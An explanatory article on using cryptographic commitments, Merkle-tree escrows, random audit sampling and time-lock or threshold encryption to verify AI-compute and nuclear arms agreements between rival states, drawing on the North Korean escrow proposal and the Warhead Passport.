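# Cryptographic commitments and timed release for verifying AI agreements between rival states

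## What a cryptographic commitment can do for an arms agreement

A cryptographic commitment is a short code that binds a party to a record without revealing it. The party hands over the code and keeps the record to itself. If it later shows the record, anyone who holds the code can confirm that the record has not changed since. Commitments are appealing for arms agreements because these depend on declarations that governments are reluctant to make. Philippe, Glaser and Felten recount in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* that a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences suggested in 2005 that cryptography could ease the disclosure of nuclear weapons data. Researchers have since applied the idea to artificial intelligence, where states would declare chips, data centres and the computations that run on them.

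The prover is the party whose conduct is in question. The verifier is the party that checks the prover's claims, or a body acting for that party. In a treaty between two powers, each state would normally be both. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. For AI, it adds that the check must not compromise the security of the system or the owner's proprietary information.

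No AI agreement between rival states uses these tools yet. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI, but neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

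A verifier would like to see the weights of the prover's model, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model, because they would show what the prover has built. It would also like logs of customers' requests, which would show what the prover's data centres are used for, and a list of sites, which would show where to look. But anyone who obtains the weights can run the model, the logs contain other people's data, and an attacker could use the list of sites to choose targets.

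This difficulty long predates AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that it is the main reason states so seldom limit their arms. A deal needs monitoring that is likely enough to detect cheating but does not give the monitoring side so much information that the balance of power shifts. When an inspector needs largely the same facts an attacker would want, no degree of openness meets both requirements.

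Their model makes the first requirement exact. Take a state that has promised not to arm, admits no inspectors and is considering arming in secret. With some of the symbols simplified, a deal is possible only if

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G - c$$

Here $\lambda$ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, at which point everyone sees it, and $\tau$ is the chance that the other side detects a round that has not succeeded. $S$ is the value the deal creates over what the two sides would get if it collapsed, $G$ is what the cheater gains from being newly armed, $c$ is the cost of the attempt, and $\delta$ is the weight the state puts on the next period. The left side is what the cheater stands to lose, weighted by the chance of losing it, and the right side is what it expects to gain. Admitting inspectors raises $\tau$, which helps deter cheating.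 But it also gives the side that sent them an advantage in a war or an arms race, and that side may then prefer to break the deal and use what it has learned. A commitment scheme is meant to raise $\tau$ without changing the balance of power.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three cases, which together account for almost 40% of global arming in the past two centuries. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the results to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered only capital ship construction, which each power could verify through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise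 covered arms that the superpowers could monitor from outside.

A satellite can photograph a data centre, but a rival cannot reliably learn from a distance what its chips are computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that verifying rules on such computations requires the cooperation of the party being checked. They rate an agreement to regulate data-centre computations as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort.

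The severity of the trade-off depends, in their account, on how sensitive the information is, how much a mechanism reveals beyond what the agreement requires, and how much the verifier's intelligence services already know. For example, an inspector who could find every chip in its declared place would learn a great deal about compliance, but a military that relies on those chips will not want a rival to know where they are. The UN board also considers the trade-off most severe where a location or a figure for computing capacity could reveal something else of strategic value. Cryptography can limit what the verifier receives to little more than the check requires, though it cannot make the information less sensitive. The UN board lists cryptographic audit trails among the techniques to begin with, because sophisticated on-chip verification would take a few years to develop and install.

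### Building a commitment

A cryptographic commitment relies on a hash, a short code of fixed length (typically 256 or 512 bits) that a public algorithm computes from data of any size. The same data always give the same hash, and a small change in the data gives a completely different one. According to Philippe and colleagues, a reliable algorithm must also make it infeasible to work back from a hash to a message that produces it, or to find two different messages with the same hash. With a hash of $n$ bits, brute force takes about $2^n$ attempts for the first task and about $2^{n/2}$ for the second. For a 256-bit hash, even the easier task takes about $3 \times 10^{38}$ attempts.

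A commitment has to be hiding, meaning that the verifier cannot read the record from the code, and binding, meaning that the prover cannot later produce a different record that matches the code. A hash by itself does not provide both, as a small example shows.

Suppose a state has 41,250 AI chips at a site and agrees to commit to that number now and reveal it next year. It hashes "41250" and sends the result to the verifier. The verifier knows that the site holds between zero and a million chips, so it hashes every whole number in that range and looks for the match, which takes a laptop about a second. This works even though the hash function is sound, because the number has too few possible values. Philippe and colleagues therefore say that a hash is hard to reverse only if the hashed values come from a random distribution with high entropy, meaning a pool too large to search. Almost nothing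 that a treaty would count or list meets that condition on its own. Chip counts, warhead counts, map coordinates and yes-or-no answers are all easy to enumerate.

The remedy is a nonce, a fresh random number mixed into the commitment. The state draws 256 random bits, $r$, appends them to the count and hashes the two together:

$$C = H(41250 \parallel r)$$

Now the verifier would have to try each possible count with each of the roughly $10^{77}$ possible values of $r$. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for checking how an outside provider has fine-tuned a language model, builds its commitments this way, with a new 256-bit random value (called a "salt" in the paper) for every step of the training record.

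To open a commitment is to show the committed record so that others can check it against the commitment. Next year the state sends 41,250 and $r$, and the verifier hashes them and checks whether the result equals $C$. If the state then wants to report 30,000 instead, it must find another number $r'$ for which $H(30000 \parallel r')$ also equals $C$, which is the infeasible task described above.

Each record needs a new nonce every time the state commits to it, because reusing a nonce can reveal what the commitment is meant to hide. If the state uses one nonce for all its sites, opening the first record reveals that nonce, and the verifier can then work out the other counts by checking guesses against their codes. If the state reuses a site's nonce the next year, the verifier can tell from an unchanged code that the count has not changed.

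Philippe and colleagues put a second random number, supplied by the other side, into each commitment. The prover could not have known that number before receiving it, so its presence shows that the prover made the commitment afterwards.

Rivals also have to agree on a hash function, and each may suspect the other's choice. Each state can name a function it trusts, and the two can use a combination that stays secure as long as either function does. Harack and colleagues suggest a simpler method, using several separate hashes of the same record. This makes cheating harder, because a false record would have to match all of them, but it also puts secrecy at greater risk, because a single leaky function can reveal something about the record. They therefore restrict the idea to modern, well-designed algorithms. A hash function can also become insecure over the life of a treaty. Researchers eventually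 produced two documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older standard, as cryptographers had expected for many years. Philippe and colleagues propose that the prover commit again with a stronger combination of functions when such doubts arise.

A commitment must also be traceable to the state that made it, and a digital signature makes this possible. The state signs the hash with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm where the signature came from. The state cannot later deny having made the commitment. If each year's signature also covers a hash of the previous year's signed commitment, the state is bound to the whole series and cannot replace one year's entry without detection.

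### Many records under one code

A state with hundreds of sites, or a data centre with billions of records, could commit to all of them with a Merkle tree. This is a tree of hashes whose single top hash commits to every record, and the prover can open any one record without opening the others. Separate commitments would also allow this, but the prover would have to hand over one for each site or record. If the prover instead hashed the whole archive at once, it could open only the whole archive.

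Suppose a state has four sites and makes commitments $c_1$ to $c_4$, each from a site's count and a nonce as above. It hashes $c_1$ and $c_2$ together to get $a$, hashes $c_3$ and $c_4$ together to get $b$, and hashes $a$ and $b$ together to get the top hash. It gives the verifier only the top hash. To open the third site, it sends that site's count and nonce, along with $c_4$ and $a$. The verifier computes $c_3$ from the count and nonce, then $b$, then the top hash, and checks that the result matches the one it received at the start. The verifier learns only the third site's count. Sending $c_4$ is safe only because $c_4$ has its own nonce. If the state had hashed the counts without nonces, each opening would have let the verifier find a neighbouring site's count by hashing guesses until one matched.

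Openings stay small even with many records, because doubling the number of records adds just one hash to each opening. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a study of tampering with compressed language models, gives figures for a tree of 25 levels, which can hold about 33 million records. Each opening needs the record itself and about 25 neighbouring hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 800 bytes of hashes.

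### From record to check

Most of the proposals for AI share a cycle of five steps, however different their hardware.

1. The prover, or a device that both sides accept, records something: an inventory of chips, a stretch of network traffic, the state of a model in the middle of training.
2. The prover commits to the record, and the verifier stores the code.
3. The verifier issues a challenge, a demand that the prover open particular commitments, usually a random sample.
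4. The prover opens them.
5. The verifier recomputes the hashes to confirm that these are the committed records, and then tests what the records contain.

The last step is to match the hash, which takes an instant, and then test the content, which takes more work. The test may involve sending someone to count chips, or a replay, which means running a recorded AI computation again to see whether it gives the recorded result.

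*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that follows this cycle closely. Network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a data link, hash everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The verifier keeps the hashes and the prover keeps the traffic. To open a commitment when challenged, the prover sends the traffic to a separate facility that runs the compliance check, so the verifier's staff never read it. Other proposals change the opening step by using either a time-lock puzzle, which is an encryption that takes a set number of consecutive computing steps to undo, or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about the hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In all of these designs, the prover has to store every committed record for as long as the agreement requires,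 because it cannot open a record it has lost.

If the prover can foresee which records the verifier will ask for, it can keep those accurate and falsify the rest. The detection guarantee in *ReplayAudit* therefore holds only if the set of bad records is final before anyone draws the random numbers that select the sample.

Letting the verifier choose freely which records to challenge is also a poor solution between rivals, because it could pick whatever it most wants to read. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), a design for a network in which strangers run AI models for one another, has a selection rule that would also suit states. The system hashes each logged record together with a public random value that is released only after the logging deadline. If the result, read as a fraction between 0 and 1, falls below a published audit rate, that record is audited. Anyone can repeat the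 calculation, so nobody can steer the selection. A missing record goes to a dispute procedure and is not treated as one the draw skipped.

Two states that trust no outside source of random numbers can generate their own, again using commitments. Each state commits to a random number, then both open their commitments and combine the two numbers. Neither can control the result, because each fixed its number before seeing the other's. The state that opens second could still refuse to do so if it dislikes the result, so the agreement has to count a refusal as a failed check.

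### How many records to open

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the committed records is false, and that the check always recognises a false record when it meets one. One random challenge misses the false records with probability $1-p$. If the verifier makes $k$ independent challenges, all of them miss with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the chance of catching at least one false record is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Cankaya and colleagues apply the formula to a prover that misreports 0.1% of its records. With 3,200 challenges, the chance that all of them miss the false records is $0.999^{3200}$, or about 4%, so the verifier catches the prover with a probability of about 96%. This probability does not depend on the total number of records. If there are a billion, the prover has opened only about three in every million. Commitments are attractive because such a small disclosure supports a conclusion about the whole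 archive.

The bargain gets worse as the false fraction shrinks. The formula gives these values:

| False fraction of records | Chance of detection with 3,200 challenges | Challenges needed for about 96% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | practically certain | 320 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 3,200 |
| 0.01% | 27% | 32,000 |
| 0.001% | 3% | 320,000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.3% | 3.2 million |

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* proves that if $m$ of $N$ records are false, the number of random checks a verifier needs for a given confidence grows in proportion to $N/m$. If the prover falsifies a hundredth as many records, the verifier must check a hundred times as many, and no other way of drawing the random sample avoids this. If only one record is false, a verifier that opens $k$ records has exactly a $k/N$ chance of detecting it.

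Random sampling is therefore better at catching cheating that has to be spread over many records than cheating that fits into a few. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes a scheme for auditing a provider's fine-tuning and use of a model, gives an example where sampling works well. If 100 of 1,000 blocks of a computation are false, checking just ten finds at least one of them about 65% of the time. But if a list of 150 sites has one false entry, opening 15 of them, already a large disclosure, gives the verifier only a 10% chance of finding it. Even a small fraction can also be a large number of records. A tenth of a percent of a trillion records is a billion, and a sample of 3,200 is no more likely to expose them than to expose a thousand false records in a million. Whether a prover could do serious harm with the fraction of false records that sampling is likely to miss depends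 on what a record contains, and a negotiator would have to settle that before choosing $k$.

The formula also assumes that the final check makes no mistakes. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* describes a judge of audited work by the rate $d$ at which it recognises an audited cheat and the rate $f$ at which it condemns an honest job. Including $d$ changes the chance of detection to $1-(1-pd)^k$, so a judge that recognises only half of the false records lowers the 96% to about 80%. The false accusations measured by $f$ are more awkward for diplomacy. If the judge wrongly flags one honest record in a thousand, 3,200 challenges to an honest state will produce about three false accusations on average, and at least one with a probability of 96%. Comparing hashes hardly ever causes such errors, but replays can, because AI computations do not always give identical results when run twice.

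### Truth and omission

A valid opening shows that the opened record is the committed one, but not that the record is true. Suppose that the state in the example had 60,000 chips at its site when it committed to 41,250. The hash would match and the signature would be valid even though the number was false. *ReplayAudit* makes the same point about training records, where a valid hash alone does not certify that anyone ran the computation. Only evidence from outside the commitment, such as an inspector's count, a replay or a tap on the cable, can show that a record is true.

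With a commitment, a prover that wants to lie must choose its lie before it knows which records the verifier will select or what the verifier's intelligence services will discover, and it cannot change the story afterwards to fit. This is a considerable handicap for a state that expects real inspections, but no handicap if it expects none.

Omissions are harder to deal with. Philippe and colleagues distinguish the correctness of a declaration from its completeness, and sampling tests only correctness. The verifier draws its challenges from the committed records, so it will never challenge a site the state left out, however large $k$ is. For the same reason, sampling cannot detect undeclared compute, meaning chips and data centres that a party has hidden.

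Harack and colleagues trace this to a general asymmetry. A state can easily show that it has something but can hardly ever show that it does not. They observe that, in practice, verifiers start from what a state has declared, search separately for gaps and contradictions, and use the fact that computing power is finite. If a verifier knows that a state owns 500,000 chips, and the state can account for everything that 490,000 of them did, then at most 10,000 chips in the known stock could have done forbidden work. That reasoning is only as reliable as the figure of 500,000, which a state can falsify by making chips in secret, without altering any commitment.

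## The nuclear model: a sealed declaration opened site by site

Omissions were a central worry in the 2018 talks between the United States and North Korea, when Philippe and colleagues designed a way for North Korea to declare its whole nuclear programme without immediately revealing it. They call the scheme an escrow, although no third party holds the declaration. North Korea would keep the declaration, hand over a single hash that commits to it, and open it piece by piece as the talks advanced.

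### Why a declaration is also a target list

Earlier American plans asked North Korea for the location, type and status of every nuclear weapon, a description of every facility that had designed, made, tested or stored them, and the quantities of its nuclear material. A full list would probably cover 100 to 200 sites. If the talks collapsed, the United States would still have the list and could use it to plan a preventive attack. But the United States had publicly committed itself to verifiable denuclearisation, so it could hardly accept a deal without such a declaration.

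The escrow lets a state commit to a declaration before disclosing its contents. North Korean diplomats could bring the hash to the first meeting on a piece of paper. The United States would learn nothing from it that day, but North Korea would be bound to what it had declared.

At that point the United States could not tell the hash of a full declaration from a random 256-bit number. North Korea would have to open at least one site, perhaps one already widely known, to show that there is a declaration behind the hash. Opening that site would verify only the part of the tree that leads to it. If the rest were junk, North Korea could not open anything in it, so the agreement would have to treat any opening that North Korea cannot or will not supply as a failed check.

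### A leaf for every point on the map

The escrow is a Merkle tree, and its bottom entries are called leaves. Philippe and colleagues give a leaf to every point on a map grid, whether or not there is a site there. The grid runs from 37.5° to 43.5° north and from 124° to 131° east, with a point at every minute (a sixtieth of a degree), the resolution that existing arms control agreements use for coordinates. Neighbouring points are about 1.15 miles apart from north to south and 0.89 miles from east to west. The number of points is

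$$7 \times 6 \times 60^2 = 151{,}200$$

The coordinates of a point also give the route to its leaf. A point's column and row numbers each take nine binary digits. Column 420 is 110100100 and row 360 is 101101000, so the path to the far corner of the grid is 110100100101101000. If 0 means "go left" and 1 means "go right", following these digits from the top of the tree leads to one leaf after 18 turns. A tree of this depth can hold $2^{18}$, or 262,144, leaves.

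Empty points have commitments too, so nobody can count the sites by counting leaves. Empty leaves also need nonces, because otherwise every "no site here" entry would have the same recognisable hash. Committing to empty points also lets North Korea prove that it declared nothing at a particular place. It cannot keep two versions of the same place in reserve, because each path leads to only one leaf.

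To open one leaf, North Korea sends the record, its nonce and the 18 neighbouring hashes needed to compute the top hash. At 32 bytes each, the hashes total 576 bytes. This total grows slowly with the area covered. A rectangle large enough for mainland China, 62 degrees by 36, has about 8 million points and needs a 24-digit path, so the hashes total 768 bytes.

Each record has two layers. The outer message contains both North Korea's nonce and a random number from an outside party, along with the site's type, coordinates and status, and the hash of an inner message. The inner message lists the warheads and missiles at the site and the amounts and isotopic make-up of the uranium and plutonium there. North Korea can open the outer message to show that a storage site exists, and keep the inner one sealed until shortly before inspectors arrive. The inner message should have its own nonce.

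The outside party's number dates the record, so North Korea cannot present a years-old hash as a new declaration. It could still copy an out-of-date inventory into a new message.

### Inspections and challenges

Philippe and colleagues apply the escrow to a freeze, a possible first phase of denuclearisation. North Korea would stop producing fissile material and weapon components and put its existing weapons into monitored storage. It would commit to the inventory of each site and promise not to move anything between sites, which satellites could help to check. It would then open one site at a time and let American inspectors compare the committed inventory with what they find. The inspectors could tag each warhead to recognise it if it turned up elsewhere.

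The grid also lets the United States check for sites that North Korea left out, which random sampling cannot find. If the United States suspects forbidden activity somewhere, it sends the coordinates, and North Korea must show whether it declared a site there. If it did, both sides wait for a scheduled inspection, and if it did not, North Korea must allow a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden is happening. North Korea would have to decide which sites to leave out before it knew which places the United States suspected, and Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of being caught gives it a reason to declare everything.

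The test depends on a well-founded suspicion and a right to inspect that North Korea will honour, neither of which cryptography can supply. The United States learns from each answer whether North Korea has declared a site at that point, so with unlimited challenges it could recover the whole target list. North Korea also learns what American intelligence has noticed each time it receives a challenge. The agreement would therefore have to limit the number of challenges, a matter the proposal leaves open.

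The size of the grid squares is also a problem, because a square of roughly one square mile could easily contain both a declared building and a hidden one. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to declared nuclear facilities (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The record would have to describe a site in enough detail that a hidden building would contradict it.

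How much early inspections reveal depends on who chooses the order in which sites are opened. Suppose North Korea declares 150 sites and the records of 15 are false. If 15 sites are chosen at random for inspection, the chance of finding at least one false record is about 81%. If North Korea chooses the order, it can leave the false ones until last, and the United States could inspect 135 sites without finding anything wrong. Philippe and colleagues accept that random selection would give more confidence, but they expect North Korea to prefer its own order, starting with sites that are already known or less sensitive. That may be the only pace it would accept, but for a long time, inspections that found nothing wrong would be weak evidence about the sites still sealed.

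Drawing grid points at random would also rarely select a site, since only about one point in a thousand has one. For the draw, North Korea could commit to a separate numbered list of its declared sites, but this would reveal how many there are.

### What an attacker would have to compute

An American analyst who wanted to read the sealed map would have to reverse a hash, which takes about $2^n$ attempts for a hash of $n$ bits. North Korea could try to prepare two declarations with the same hash, known as a collision, and decide later which to open. Finding a collision takes only about $2^{n/2}$ attempts, but for a 256-bit hash, a machine that computed $10^{21}$ hashes a second would still need about ten billion years.

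A collision helps only a state that has both versions ready before it commits. To replace a declaration it has already handed over, a state must find a second message with the same hash, which again takes about $2^n$ attempts. So if researchers learn to produce collisions in the hash function ten years into a treaty, the old declarations remain binding unless the same method also finds second messages for existing hashes.

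These figures assume that neither side has a secret shortcut, which is why rivals might combine two hash functions. Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, a paper written with Daniil Zhukov, combines the American standard SHA-256 with a Russian one, GOST R 34.11-94, by writing the two hashes one after the other:

$$H(x) = H_{US}(x) \parallel H_{RU}(x)$$

Two records match only if both halves match, so a forger has to find a pair that collides under both functions. This makes the commitment binding even if one function is weak, but secrecy still depends on both.

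*Robust multi property combiners for hash functions revisited* (Fischlin, Lehmann and Pietrzak, 2008) describes ways to combine two hash functions that preserve several security properties at once. The combined output is twice as long as a single hash, which matches the known minimum for combinations that treat the two functions as black boxes. A modified version also preserves one-wayness, the difficulty of working back from a hash to its input, but only for inputs of a fixed length. The parties to a treaty could meet that condition by padding every record to the same size. With double-length hashes, an opening in the North Korean tree would need 1,152 bytes of hashes, which is still trivial.

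### Following warheads over time

Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, propose that nuclear states commit to the numbers, types and storage locations of their warheads now, before any treaty limits them. A state can start a series of yearly declarations alone, chaining each one to the last, but it cannot add missing years afterwards. Under a later treaty, it could open the old records to show where a particular warhead had come from, which would make it harder to present a dummy for dismantlement. The records could also make tags unnecessary, because the host would open selected entries and inspectors would compare them with the actual inventory at a site.

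The Warhead Passport, the system Perry and Zhukov describe, keeps a separate chain of records for every warhead. Whenever someone moves, repairs, inspects or dismantles a warhead, its owner fills in a record of 11 fields, including the time, location, status, operation and staff responsible. One field holds the top hash of the warhead's previous record, which links the two records. The owner hashes each field with its own random value, joins the hashes in a small Merkle tree and sends the top hash to the other side as a commitment. With each commitment, the owner sends a zero-knowledge proof that the change from the previous record obeys the treaty's rules.

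Until the owner opens a link, the other side cannot tell which commitments concern the same warhead or how many warheads there are. At agreed intervals, it can pick a commitment and ask for particular fields. In one of the paper's examples, Russia asks the United States for the operation and location in one record and learns that the operation was maintenance and the location was Pantex, in Texas. The answer also includes the link to the previous record. Russia can deduce from the treaty's rules that the warhead was already at Pantex and inactive at the time of that earlier record, which is still unopened. An opening can therefore disclose more than the fields in it, and the rules that make cheating difficult also allow such deductions. Negotiators would have to work out what each possible combination of answers would reveal.

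The system has a procedure for honest accidents. In another example, a blizzard delays a Russian train by 24 hours, and the shipment exceeds its permitted travel time of 72 to 80 hours. Russia cannot prove it kept to the rule, so it marks the record as an exception and explains what happened. The United States either accepts the explanation or takes the matter to the treaty's joint commission. The two states must also agree on the penalties for a breach before the exchange begins.

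Perry and Zhukov built a prototype and tested it on invented records. Each update took about 37 minutes to compute on a rented server with 64 GB of memory, while the other side could check the result in under 25 milliseconds. At 10,000 updates a day, the rate they use to estimate storage, the provers would need about 260 such servers running around the clock, and the verifiers would have to store only about 22 GB after 30 years. Much of the computation is needed because of distrust over hash functions. By one measure, SHA-256 alone takes more than 200 times as much computation as a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs, and the prototype has to run the Russian function as well.

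The two governments would generate the commitments from the inventory databases they already run, so the scheme certifies only their records. Perry and Zhukov argue that these databases are accurate because an error could mean a lost weapon, and because a satellite or a spy might expose a false second set of books. This is a good reason to expect few mistakes in the records of warheads that a state intends to declare, but a weaker reason to expect a state to record a reserve it wants to hide. Perry and Zhukov describe tracking warheads without intrusive inspections, but they also say that the system must complement on-site inspections and other monitoring.

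### A public draw without a treaty

In 2025, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research published a simpler scheme that does use a random draw. Patton and Podvig's *Verification Without a Treaty* describes "demonstrative verification", in which a state makes a promise on its own initiative and publicly proves that it is keeping it. Their example is a state with 300 missile silos that promises to load no more than 100 of them.

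The state publishes the names and coordinates of all 300 silos. It also publishes a list of 200 hashes, each of which commits to the name of an empty silo and a random number. Every six months it must show that one of the 200 is empty. The day before each showing, at a time fixed in advance, it takes a random number published by the University of Chile and uses a known formula to convert it into two positions on the list. It reveals the silo names and random numbers behind those two hashes, and another part of the university's number decides which of the two silos it must show. It can leave the lid open long enough for commercial satellites to photograph the silo, which is good evidence because missiles and warheads need a controlled environment. Or it can stream the opening live and leave a painted pattern beside the silo for satellites to photograph later.

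Patton and Podvig think a day's notice is too short for the state to empty a loaded silo. But they estimate that removing the warheads would take at least several hours and removing the missile several more, so a shorter notice would seem safer.

A more serious weakness of the list is that it can include the same silo twice. Suppose the state has really loaded 150 silos, which leaves it 50 empty ones short. If it fills the gap with loaded silos, each demonstration has a 25% chance of exposing it. But it could instead list 50 of its empty silos twice, and then every silo it had to show would be empty. Patton and Podvig have the state open a second entry to guard against duplicates, but they acknowledge that the chance of finding one is small. Here it is about 0.25% per demonstration, or 5% over ten years. The chance would rise to roughly 85% if the state kept the same list throughout and observers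 compared all the openings, but the scheme lets the state issue a new list whenever it likes. Giving each silo a single leaf, as in the North Korean grid, would rule out duplicates, and the draw would then sometimes fall on a loaded silo and reveal it.

The published example calls for a long random number in each entry but uses only ten digits. An adversary could read the whole list with about $3 \times 10^{12}$ guesses, which takes five minutes on a machine that computes ten billion hashes a second. Using 256 random bits would make this guessing infeasible without changing the rest of the design.

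### What carries over to AI chips

Baker reviewed the record of nuclear verification to see what it implies for treaties on training large AI models. In each of the three main families of nuclear agreement (non-proliferation, arms limitation and test bans), the strongest widely used system has had no known major failure. Earlier systems did fail, mostly because of undeclared sites. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was inspecting their declared ones. Some negotiators of the inspections had apparently assumed that national intelligence agencies would find and report hidden plants. States gave the IAEA wider powers to look for them only after the Gulf War of 1991 exposed how close Iraq had come to a bomb. An escrow for data centres would have the same gap without a right to inspect undeclared sites.

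The record on secrecy is more encouraging. Nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker concludes that states could manage the disclosure of data-centre locations too. If so, few civilian data centres would need to be hidden in a grid, and an escrow would be more useful for military sites and for the number of chips at each site. But the two superpowers could each retaliate after an attack, so a state that fears a disarming first strike, as North Korea does, has less reason to follow their example.

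The nuclear systems also grew in stages. International inspectors began with research reactors, then covered all declared facilities, and only later looked for undeclared ones. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI that can expand. An escrow would suit this approach because a state can begin with a single hash. Rough calculations in the study put the direct cost of inspecting data centres at or below what states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation, provided that the rules cover only very large computations and that ordinary consumer chips can't be used to get round them. Baker also warned in 2023 that governments gave AI security a fairly low priority and would probably tolerate less cost and disruption for it than they did for nuclear weapons.

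Inspectors who have counted the warheads at a site know most of what they need to verify a limit on warheads. A count of chips is much less informative, because the same chips can forecast the weather in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon without being moved. North Korea's promise not to move its weapons is partly verifiable because satellites can detect vehicles, but they cannot detect a change of program. Removing a missile takes hours of heavy work, whereas an operator with a day's notice of an inspection could stop a forbidden computation and delete the results in far less time. A sealed inventory would therefore have to be supplemented by commitments made while the chips are running. Baker gives the example of hardware that could keep a tamper-evident log of each chip's activity.

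## Timed release: records that open on a set date

Timed release is any arrangement that makes a sealed record readable at a set time. Commitments made while chips are running would cover records that are most sensitive when new. A log of a training run, for example, could help a rival repeat the run, but it is worth less once the rival has better methods of its own. A state that refuses to open such a log today might therefore agree to open it in two years.

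Delay protects some records more than others. A model's weights matter less once anyone can download a better model, but a data centre stays where it is for decades, so a list of sites would be almost as useful to an attacker after two years as on the day of signing. Delay also means that the verifier learns of a violation only when the record opens, which may be too late to respond.

Timed release can also open records automatically. In the schemes described so far, a state that quits the agreement can keep its records secret, because the verifier holds only hashes. With automatic opening, the records become readable even if the state quits. North Korea would be very unlikely to accept this for its map of nuclear sites, since the United States would then get the map even if the talks collapsed. A state might accept it for records that lose their value with age.

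A record can open automatically only if the verifier, or someone both sides trust, holds an encrypted copy of it as well as the hash, because a 256-bit hash is too short to contain the record. This makes a failure more serious, since a rival that breaks the seal early can read everything. The prover can encrypt the record with an ordinary key, so that only this short key needs a timed seal.

### Dividing the key among several holders

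*Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes two ways to delay the opening of a record. Trusted agents can promise to keep a secret until a set date, or a puzzle can force the reader to spend a known amount of time computing first.

To avoid relying on a single agent, the owner splits the key into $d$ shares, so that any $\theta$ of them can rebuild it and fewer reveal nothing. If $\theta$ holders collude, they can open the record early. If $d-\theta+1$ holders refuse to cooperate or no longer exist, the record stays sealed. These two numbers add up to $d+1$, so for a fixed $d$, raising the threshold makes it harder to open the record early but easier to keep it sealed past its release date.

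Suppose the prover appoints three holders, the verifier appoints three, and three are neutral. With a threshold of five, the verifier's holders need two neutral holders to open the record early, and the prover's holders need two to block its release on the set date. If the prover insists on a threshold of seven, the verifier's holders cannot open the record early even with all three neutral holders, but the prover's three can block its release on their own. A refusal is at least visible on the set date, whereas an early opening may leave no trace because the holders can pool their shares in private.

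Agents do not have to store anything for the parties. Rivest and colleagues propose that each agent publish a new secret at regular intervals, such as every hour, and on request encrypt a share under a secret that it will publish later. Anyone can compute an agent's earlier secrets from its latest one, but not its future ones, so the latest secrets are enough to open every record whose date has passed.

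The League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and foundations, already provides something similar with drand, a public beacon that publishes a signed value at fixed intervals, originally every 30 seconds. *tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) uses these signatures as keys for timed release. The network's members jointly hold a secret number $s$ that none of them knows in full. The network's public key is $P = sG$, where $G$ is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. In round $\rho$, the network will publish the signature $\pi = sH(\rho)$, where $H$ converts the round number into another point. The scheme also needs a pairing, a function $e$ such that $e(aX, bY) = e(X,Y)^{ab}$.

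To seal a record until round $\rho$, the owner picks a random number $r$, publishes $U = rG$ and computes $e(P, H(\rho))^r$, which it uses to mask the record's key. Once the signature is out, anyone can compute $e(U, \pi)$ and remove the mask, because

$$e(P, H(\rho))^r = e(G, H(\rho))^{rs} = e(U, \pi)$$

The owner can encrypt the record years ahead, since this requires only the public key and the round number. The reader needs $\pi$ to decrypt it, and nobody can compute $\pi$ until enough members sign.

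The members do not know who has sealed what, so they cannot withhold one state's record without stopping the beacon for everyone. But a group large enough to sign one round can secretly sign all future rounds and read everything sealed with the beacon. When Gailly and colleagues wrote, the network had 23 nodes and a threshold of 13, so 13 corrupt nodes could have opened records early and 11 could have halted the beacon. According to drand's *Timelock Encryption*, a newer network called quicknet started with 22 nodes run by 18 organisations. Where one organisation runs several nodes, an attacker could reach the threshold by corrupting fewer organisations than nodes.

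These organisations joined to supply random numbers, not to guard the secrets of a great power, and a government can pressure those within its territory. Two rival states could instead run the published software on nodes they choose together. They would have to keep that network running until the last sealed record opens, because if its members lose their shares of $s$, nobody can open the remaining records.

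### Replacing the holders with a computation

Each step in opening a time-lock puzzle needs the result of the previous one, so extra machines do not help. Rivest and colleagues explain that encrypting the record with a short key and letting the reader try every possible key would not work. A thousand machines could share the search and finish in about a thousandth of the time, and a lucky searcher could find the key early.

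Their puzzle uses repeated squaring. The maker multiplies two large secret primes $p$ and $q$ to get $n$, and publishes $n$, a starting number $a$ and a number of steps $t$. The solver has to find

$$b = a^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where "mod $n$" means the remainder after division by $n$. The solver squares $a$, takes the remainder, squares that, and continues until it has done $t$ squarings. Nobody knows a much faster method for someone who has only $n$. The maker, who knows the primes, can take a shortcut. It computes $\varphi(n) = (p-1)(q-1)$, reduces the huge exponent to $e = 2^t \bmod \varphi(n)$, and gets the same answer from $a^e \bmod n$. Working out $\varphi(n)$ from $n$ is as hard as factoring $n$.

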